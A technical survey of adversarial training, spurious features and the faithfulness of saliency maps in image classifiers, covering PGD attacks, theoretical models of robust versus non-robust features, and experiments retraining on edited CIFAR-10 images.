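# Robust Training and Human-Meaningful Features in Neural Networks

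## Features, robustness and human meaning: the terms of the question

Robust training is a family of methods for fitting a neural network so that it keeps giving the right answer when someone tampers with its input, or when the data it is used on differ from its training data. Researchers developed these methods for security and reliability, but around 2018 some of them noticed that image classifiers trained this way seemed to respond to the parts of a picture that people also find important, while ordinary classifiers responded to what looked like noise. If the effect is real and general, robust training is also a way to get networks that people can understand. Whether it is real depends on what "feature", "robustness" and "explanation" mean, and researchers have often used these words loosely.

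A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the correct labels, averaged over many labelled examples. This procedure does not specify which properties of the picture the network should use.

### A cow on grass

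*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that a commercial image-tagging service gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For a third cow, also by the water, the closest label was "mammal". These results suggest that the network had learned to associate cows with grass.

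*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number, such as how furry an image looks or what share of its pixels are green. If cows are labelled $y=+1$ and everything else $y=-1$, a feature $f$, rescaled to average zero, is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$, meaning that it tends to be high when there is a cow. Greenness is therefore useful in a data set where cows mostly stand in meadows. Ordinary training rewards the use of both greenness and horns because both lower the loss.

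A feature can be useful in the data without the model using it. Reliance on a feature is how much the model's output changes when someone removes the feature, alters it or makes it conflict with another. To measure how much a model relies on grass to recognize cows, one can test it on images of a cow on sand or a meadow without a cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a failure on the second kind of image, in which a network may label a lush hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

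"Feature" can also refer to something inside the network. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called its activations, and a direction in the space of those numbers can carry information about the answer, just as greenness does. Finding that information doesn't show that the network relies on it. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works on interpretability, points out that a small model can learn to read a property from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use that property.

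The cow's shape is a core feature because it is part of what makes the animal a cow, while the grass is a spurious feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, so the label is partly a prediction about future data. When new data differ from the training data, the usual term is distribution shift. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one such shift using pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Their classifier got 19% of animal pictures wrong at camera locations it had seen in training and 41% wrong at new locations, although the mix of species was much the same. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, so a gap remained even with most of the background removed. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites, so the background may be only part of the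 cause.

### Training against an attacker

Grass is large and easy to see, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that such a change exists for virtually any image a network classifies correctly, although random noise has to be very strong before it fools the same network. Few directions of change are harmful, so an attacker has to search for them.

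Adversarial training puts that search inside the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which for a training set of $n$ images reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for one training image and $y_i$ for its label, $L$ for the loss and $\delta_i$ for the attacker's change to that image. The inner maximization finds the allowed change to each image that makes the loss largest, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. The set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes is the threat model. It usually contains every change whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is within a budget $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the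 largest absolute change to any single value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction (up or down) that raises the loss. It moves every value a small fixed step in that direction, then pulls back any value that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original. In symbols, one round is

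$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step and $\Pi$ the pulling back. After some number of rounds the altered image takes the place of the original in training.

PGD can miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has good support, but there may still be rare, worse points that gradients do not lead to. A figure for robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still gets right under attack, therefore applies only to a particular attack and threat model. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs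 in ten classes.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon=4/255$. Image files commonly store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so this budget lets an attacker change each value by up to four steps. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 116 to 124. That change is about 1.6% of the full range and hard to see, but the attacker can alter all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 picture at once, raising some and lowering others. The paper's $\ell_2$ budget for these pictures was 0.314, which allows a different kind of attack, such as changing a single value by about 80 steps and leaving the rest alone. Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to the other.

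Human perception enters through the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that if people do not react to any change in the set, a network that has learned to ignore all of those changes shares these invariances with people, which should push it towards more human-like features. This is a good argument, but it does not rule out a network that relies on grass to classify images, because a meadow is still green after every pixel value has changed by four steps.

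### Training for data that change

Methods for distribution shift need other information about which features to drop. Data augmentation provides it by editing the training images until the unwanted feature, or shortcut, no longer predicts the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists masking the region that contains the shortcut, generating images with combinations of feature and label that are missing from the training data, and blending images. If a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, for example, one could paste some cows onto beaches.

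Reweighting gives more influence to groups of examples that the majority would otherwise outweigh in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied to neural networks, minimises the loss on the group where the loss is highest. Like adversarial training, it is a min-max problem, but it maximises over groups instead of pixel changes. Waterbirds is a set of 4,795 pictures that combine land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. On this dataset, *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% accuracy for birds on the unusual background after ordinary training, and 83% with the group method and complete group labels.

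An invariance penalty needs training data from several environments, such as regions where cows stand on grass at different rates. Invariant risk minimisation looks for an internal representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty whenever changing that classifier would lower the loss in some environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that this works only if the spurious correlation varies between environments while the real one stays fixed. If cows stood on grass at the same rate in every region, the penalty could not separate the cow from the grass.

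### Looking inside

The input gradient is the simplest tool for seeing what a trained network responds to. It measures how fast the score for a class (or the loss) changes as each pixel changes. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel by how much it mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several methods for producing one. Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the image, SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. All of these methods apply to one image at a time.

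In feature visualisation, one picks a unit of the network, starts from noise or a photograph, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Engstrom and colleagues found that for ordinary networks the resulting images tend to look meaningless, and that extra constraints on the optimisation help only somewhat. For adversarially trained networks, the procedure produced images of recognisable things without those constraints.

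### Plausible, stable, faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its answer. Suppose a saliency map for the pasture photograph highlights the cow but not the grass. The map is plausible, but it would take further evidence to show that it is faithful and that the network recognised the cow by its shape.

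Adebayo and colleagues showed that a plausible map can fail to reflect what a network has learned. They tested Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network and draws crisp outlines of the object. They used a picture of a junco, a small bird, and a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, until nothing it had learned was left. The map did not change, so it could not have shown what the trained network had learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as essentially an edge detector, and its maps look plausible because people expect the evidence to be at the bird's edges.

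The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. The result for Integrated Gradients was less clear. The bird's outline stayed visible through several rounds of scrambling, so someone judging by eye would have missed that the signs of the scores, for or against the class, had lost all relation to the original.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the way the model works. People who could judge that would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A more direct test is to erase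 the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes.

Stability is a separate property. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Jacovi and Goldberg treat instability as evidence against faithfulness, on the assumption that a model which gives similar answers to similar inputs reasons similarly about them. That assumption is doubtful for a network that adversarial examples can fool. If a tiny change in the input switches the features the network relies on, a faithful explanation should change too. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than treat it as present or absent, but this has proved hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem, because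 the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

### Where the question came from

Tsipras and colleagues started this line of work with experiments they described as exploratory. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would pick out. When Tsipras and colleagues changed images along the gradient by much more than the training budget allowed, the images from robust networks began to look like members of another class. Later papers call this property perceptually aligned gradients.

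Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found the effect under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. They suggested that the effect might come with robustness of any kind. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) complicates that suggestion a little, because training with a small perturbation budget produced the effect even in networks that were not especially robust. An early paper, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), questioned earlier studies' use of clear-looking gradients as evidence of meaningful features, and tested whether these gradients reflected the network any better.

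A network can do well on a test set and still have flaws that the test never triggers, and AI safety researchers hoped to find such flaws by looking inside it. In a survey, Räuker and colleagues collected evidence linking this work to research on adversarial attacks. Regularising a network's input gradients tends to make it more robust, and adversarial training tends to make it easier to interpret. Interpretability tools help people construct attacks, and successful attacks reveal what a network responds to. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, has argued that the two subjects are inseparable. He also concludes that if ordinary networks owe part of their accuracy to predictive features that people cannot recognise, an analyst who relies on human intuition may never fully explain those networks. He allows that a full explanation may still be possible, though probably not in terms of features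 that people grasp intuitively. Ilyas and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that explanations both faithful and meaningful to people depend on how one trains the model.

One hope is that robustness and interpretability are two aspects of the same property. Another possibility is that both are by-products of smoother, more constrained networks and that neither causes the other. It helps to break the hope into questions that could have different answers.

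Robust training could change which features a network relies on even if people don't find those features meaningful. Clear visualizations of the features are weak evidence of such a change. Interventions on the data or the network, such as moving a cow to a different background, give better evidence.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described robust networks as "seemingly" closer to human intuition, and treated this property as still to be confirmed. Whether people can recognise the features that a robust network uses may also depend on the kind of data. Cresswell's (2025) position paper, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, notes that adversarial training often gives more interpretable features for images, but that in other kinds of data robust features do not correspond in the same way to patterns people can perceive.

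A small change to the input can completely change the explanation of those features without changing the prediction, as Cresswell also points out. Adversarial training controls the loss under such changes but does not directly constrain the saliency map. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), there is evidence that it makes saliency maps more stable when the input changes, though possibly less stable in other respects. A map that is more stable in this way could still be doing no more than highlighting edges in the input.

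## Theory: which features robust training rewards

Proving anything about which features a deep network relies on is hard, so theorists study small models on artificial data, where they choose which features exist and how well each one predicts the label. In these settings, several groups have proved that adversarial training changes which features a model uses. They describe the change differently, mostly because they make different assumptions about the data.

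### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proposed the simplest of these models. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers from which a classifier can guess it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first number is a strong feature because it usually equals the label. Each of the others is almost pure noise, shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$.

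Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. Averaging all the weak features keeps the lean at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The average is then centered three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

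An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak features is then three standard deviations from zero on the wrong side, so its sign matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can move $x_1$ only from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses this strong feature is still 95% accurate.

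No way of combining the features avoids this problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$, which is $19\delta$ here. The bound comes from the examples where the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. On clean data, this happens almost only when $x_1$ is wrong, in 5% of examples, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. Under attack, the features disagree in the 95% of examples where $x_1$ is right. The classifier can't distinguish these examples from the earlier ones, so it still follows the weak features and gets at most about 19% right.

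The bound covers what is possible, while a separate theorem in the paper covers what training actually finds for linear classifiers, which predict the sign of a weighted sum $w^\top x$. The theorem assumes slightly stronger weak features, with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 in this example. Ordinary training then gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% in both cases, because it sets the weight of every weak feature to zero.

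The reason is a short calculation. An attacker does the most damage to a weighted sum by moving each input by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, so the score for the correct answer falls by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left(-y\,w^\top\delta\right)=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

A weak feature with weight $w_i$ adds $\eta w_i$ to that score on average, and an adversary can subtract $\varepsilon w_i$. When $\varepsilon=2\eta$, the adversary can subtract twice what the feature adds. The strong feature adds $0.9\,w_1$ on average and the adversary can subtract only $0.08\,w_1$, so the strong feature is worth keeping.

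This proves that adversarial training changes which features the classifier relies on. When the features conflict, the ordinary classifier follows the weak ones and the adversarially trained classifier follows the strong one. The proof does not show that the strong feature is meaningful to humans, because $x_1$ could stand for anything. Suppose $x_1$ records whether a picture is green, 95% of the cows stand on grass, and the weak features are thousands of faint cues in the animals' coats. The adversarially trained classifier would then rely on the grass and ignore the cues from the cow itself. Theorists have also studied this possibility with a linear model of core and spurious features.

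A small experiment on handwritten digits fits the calculation. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, treating each pixel as a feature. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on the attacker's budget. The sum of the absolute weights was 41 after ordinary training and 14 after adversarial training. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few of the best-correlated pixels resisted attack better than the adversarially trained one. For this easy task, at least, choosing the right pixels was enough to produce robustness.

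### The first gradient pictures

The gradient of a linear classifier's score with respect to its input is the list of weights, so the theorem implies that this gradient will single out the strong feature after adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients for deep networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. No such theorem covered these networks, so the cleaner gradients in the plots are only analogous to the linear result.

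Tsipras and colleagues used larger $\ell_2$ budgets than in training to make the images that seemed to turn into another class. The budget was 4.7 on CIFAR-10, fifteen times the training budget, and 40 instead of 1 on ImageNet. Blending an original photograph with its altered version gave a smooth and fairly believable series of intermediate images. Networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks both produced such images.

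Tsipras and colleagues think the results looked meaningful because a robust network shares invariances with people. In their view, the set of allowed changes "encodes some prior for human perception". They also note that the right set depends on the domain. Their evidence on this point is example images, without ratings from observers.

### Why the gradients become sparse

Lunk, Krasnopolsky and colleagues, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the argument about weights to a class of nonlinear networks. Over a small enough distance, a network's output $f$ behaves like a linear function whose weights are its gradient, $f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^\top\delta$. The most that an attacker with a small budget can change the output is therefore about

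$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\nabla f(x)^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_\star .$$

The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_\star$ is the largest value this product can take for a change of size 1, so it depends on the norm used to measure the change. If the attack has an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the dual is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values. If the limit is $\ell_2$, the dual is also $\ell_2$.

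The difference is large for images. Two gradients for a CIFAR-10 image can both have Euclidean length 1, with one spread evenly over all 3,072 values and the other concentrated on a single value. An $\ell_2$ attacker can do equal damage with either. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can do $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 55$ times as much damage with the spread-out gradient, because its many small entries add up. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore favours gradients concentrated on a few values.

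Lunk and colleagues turned this approximation into a theorem using an identity that holds for certain loss functions. For these losses, adversarial training is the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times a "total variation". The total variation is how far the worst allowed change pushes the output towards the wrong label, averaged over the examples and divided by $\varepsilon$. As the budget shrinks, the total variation becomes the average dual norm of the gradient.

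For a linear classifier the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the whole penalty reduces to

$$\|w\|_1+\alpha\,\|w\|_2 ,$$

where the second term comes from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The first is the same term that removed the weak features above. It charges the same rate for each unit of weight however small the weight already is, so a feature whose benefit falls below that rate ends up at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights has almost no effect near zero and usually leaves many small weights in place.

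The theorem covers networks with two classes and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It describes a limit in which the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow without bound while the budget shrinks to zero, slowly enough for the other two to keep up. Weight decay must shrink at the same rate as the budget. Under these conditions, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible average loss on clean data. Among all such classifiers it minimises

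$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_\star\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights have to be to represent $f$.

Robust training gave up accuracy in the model with 10,000 weak features, but here, with a vanishing budget, it only chooses among classifiers that are equally good on clean data. Lunk and colleagues illustrated this choice with points in a plane, where labels inside a central square were random, so any boundary through the square was equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks produced one with stretches parallel to the axes, and training against $\ell_2$ attacks produced a roughly diagonal one. The data were the same each time, so the norm determined the boundary's direction.

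The theorem does not cover deep networks or adversarial training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but experiments suggest that the effect extends to them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets gave sparser gradients in deep networks, and even small budgets that barely affected accuracy increased sparsity somewhat. In a network of the type the theorem covers, trained to tell frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity rose from 0.12 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 (all entries equally large) to 1 (only one nonzero entry). The new value is still low, and in the ImageNet network most gradient entries were close to zero but not exactly zero.

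Two results cast doubt on sparsity as an explanation for meaningful-looking gradients. In one, Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores for a photograph of a hummingbird. In the robust networks these maps were also sparse and structured, although the picture contained neither object. A tidy map is therefore not evidence that the network has found the object, though it can still correctly show which pixels would raise the score for that class.

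The other result is that training a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_2$ attacks did not make its gradients sparser by the Hoyer measure, and larger attack budgets made them slightly less sparse. Networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks still have gradients that resemble natural images, so sparsity does not explain the resemblance in those networks.

### Sensitivity off the image manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an explanation that does cover $\ell_2$ training. It starts from the fact that photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays. If a cow turns its head or the light changes, the picture is still a photograph, but most changes to the pixels only add static. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A small change to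 an image then splits into a part along the surface and a part that leaves it.

Srinivas and colleagues call a network relatively off-manifold robust if random noise $u$ changes its output much less once one keeps only the part $u_{\text{off}}$ that leaves the surface. For very small noise, they proved that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} ,$$

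where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. A network that barely reacts to off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface. The proof replaces $f$ by its linear approximation, after which the two ratios are equal. It shows that two descriptions of a network agree, which is less than showing that one property causes the other.

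The causal claim requires an explanation of why robust training would reduce sensitivity more in some directions than in others, since the usual penalties treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues offer a plausible one. To tell cows from horses, a network's output has to change along the data manifold (the surface on which the pictures lie) between pictures of cows and pictures of horses, but nothing in the training labels requires it to change off the manifold. Training can therefore reduce off-manifold sensitivity without making the predictions worse, while reducing on-manifold sensitivity does make them worse. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step.

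Their measurements fit this account well. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, including $\ell_2$ adversarial training, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As training put more weight on robustness, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Past a certain point, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate levels of robustness and less natural beyond that.

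"Natural" has a technical meaning in that result. Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change a picture to make it more typical. They scored the similarity with LPIPS, a measure based on another neural network's activations. LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of image similarity, but the researchers used it here instead of asking people.

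A further theorem concerns a narrower surface, the signal manifold. Each image is divided into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. The gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold, since the distractor does not help predict the label. If birds appear against random backgrounds, the bird is the signal, but if cows usually stand on grass, the grass also counts as signal because it carries information about the label. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds can correlate with the class, in which case there may be no distractor at all. They hypothesize that a gradient looks meaningful to people exactly when it lies on the signal manifold, but neither theorem establishes this.

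This account and the sparsity theorem make conflicting assumptions, so the two can't be combined as they stand. The theorem requires the data to have positive density everywhere in a region of the input space, whereas the manifold account assumes that the data lie on a thin surface within that space.

### Purifying features or replacing them

So far the features have been properties of the input, and training has only decided how much to use each. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, object that such theories leave out what happens inside a network, where the hidden units learn their own features. They studied images that are sums of a few building blocks,

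$$x=\mathbf{M}z+\xi ,$$

where the columns $\mathbf{M}_1,\dots,\mathbf{M}_d$ are the blocks, $\xi$ is noise, and only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are not zero. The label depends on a weighted vote of the blocks that are present.

After ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network, the weights of a typical successful unit look roughly like this, leaving out constants:

$$w_i\;\approx\;\underbrace{\mathbf{M}_j}_{\text{one pure block}}+\;\underbrace{\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}w^\star_{j'}\,\mathbf{M}_{j'}}_{\text{a little of every other block}}$$

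$w^\star_{j'}$ is the weight of block $j'$ in the vote. The unit has learned one block plus a small amount of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture builds up because every block correlates slightly with the label on average, so gradient descent keeps adding a little of each.

A natural image barely activates the mixture, because only a few blocks are present and each contributes very little. An attacker can add a small amount of every block at once. For a change of a given length, this activates the mixture about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a natural image of the same length would, or about 100 times when $d=10{,}000$. In this setting, ordinary training gives nearly perfect accuracy on clean data and nearly zero under attack, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures and keeps the pure blocks, which brings robust accuracy close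 to 100% while changing the weights very little.

In the first model, no classifier could be both very accurate and robust, whereas here such a network exists but ordinary training fails to find it. A linear classifier could not be robust on these data because it adds up every trace, but a ReLU unit with a threshold can ignore small signals.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. Ordinary training gave 94% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 42% to 62% under attack, depending on the threat model. Starting adversarial training from the ordinary network's weights worked as well as starting from random ones, as one would expect if the ordinary network already has most of what it needs. They also found that individual units kept similar weights after adversarial training. This evidence is limited because they stopped training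 once the network reached its target accuracy, knowing that units might change much more with further training.

Later work by Li and Li (2024), *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, reached a different conclusion from different data. It divides an image into patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many more contain a weak, non-robust one that looks like noise. The paper assumes that when each patch's strength is raised to some power of at least three, the weak patches have a larger sum than the strong ones. With a power of three, for example, one patch of strength 10 contributes 1,000, and 5,000 patches of strength 1 contribute 5,000 in total. Ordinary training then learns mainly the non-robust features. Adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the others, so the network comes to use different features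 instead of cleaner versions of the old ones.

Yuanzhi Li co-wrote both papers, and their theorems do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Which assumptions better fit photographs is an empirical question. Experiments on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 support the account in Li and Li, while Allen-Zhu and Li concede that natural images have much richer structure than their model. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also found that adversarial training makes toy models drop non-robust features, which reduces superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.

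### From the theorems to people

None of these theorems models human perception, so any link to it comes from an assumption or from the author's interpretation of images. Li and Li describe their strong features as easy for people to see, but the proof uses only the features' strength. Based on visualisations, Allen-Zhu and Li write that purified features "align better with human concepts". Their theorem for $\ell_2$ attacks allows the building blocks to be any set of perpendicular directions, so if every block were a pattern of static, adversarial training would purify those patterns just as well.

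Sparsity has the same weakness, since a map that highlights one corner pixel is as sparse as possible but means nothing to a person. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues holds for any norm, so a researcher could mix the pixels with a fixed random rotation and limit the largest change in any mixed coordinate. By the same theorem, robust training would then favour gradients that are sparse in the mixed coordinates. Each of these coordinates corresponds to static across the whole image, so an ordinary saliency map of such a gradient would look like noise. Sparse gradients can look sensible in practice partly because researchers limit changes pixel by pixel, and neighbouring pixels form edges and shapes that people can see.

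In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested how closely the images that a network accepts as members of a class match natural ones. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as cats. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. The estimate for an ordinary network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class by the same measure.

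Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as this number fell, which supports the idea that robust training narrows what a network accepts. But even the most robust networks accepted a vastly larger range of images than the photographs cover. Salvatore and colleagues saw some agreement with human perception only for the few classes with the lowest numbers.

Photographs are an imperfect substitute for people in this comparison, since a person would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a toy. Including these would narrow the gap somewhat but not close it, because people do not see cats in random noise. The result is compatible with the natural-looking gradients that Srinivas and colleagues measured, because they measured them at real images. A network can respond sensibly to small changes in a photograph and still assign high confidence to a huge number of patterns that nobody would recognise.

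## Retraining on edited data: robust and non-robust features

In the theoretical models, researchers decide which features exist. Nobody has a list of the features in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to edit the training images. They then trained new networks on the edited images and tested them on ordinary photographs. If a network learns to recognise cats from data in which only one kind of feature predicts the label, that kind must be enough for recognising cats.

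They call a useful feature robust if it keeps its link to the label even after an attacker has made the most harmful change in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature is non-robust if it is useful on clean images but an attacker can reverse the link.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues began by adversarially training a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Take a training image $x$ of a cat. They recorded $g(x)$, the activations in the last layer before the output. Then they picked another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to solve

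$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The resulting picture $x_r$ gives the robust network nearly the same activations as the cat picture, and it goes into the new training set with the label "cat". The network's answer depends only on these activations, so $x_r$ keeps the features the robust network used. Its other features come from the random starting image, so they should not predict the label, provided that the adjustments do not change them. Ilyas and colleagues had to assume this, since they had no access to features that the robust network does not use.

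They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they also rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's activations. The table gives accuracies on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, with and without $\ell_2$ attacks.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
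| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on pictures from the robust network got 48% of test images right under the smaller attack, even though its training included no attacks. The control network had almost no robustness, so the rebuilding process alone does not explain this result. The new network was still much less robust than the robust network itself, as the column for the larger budget shows.

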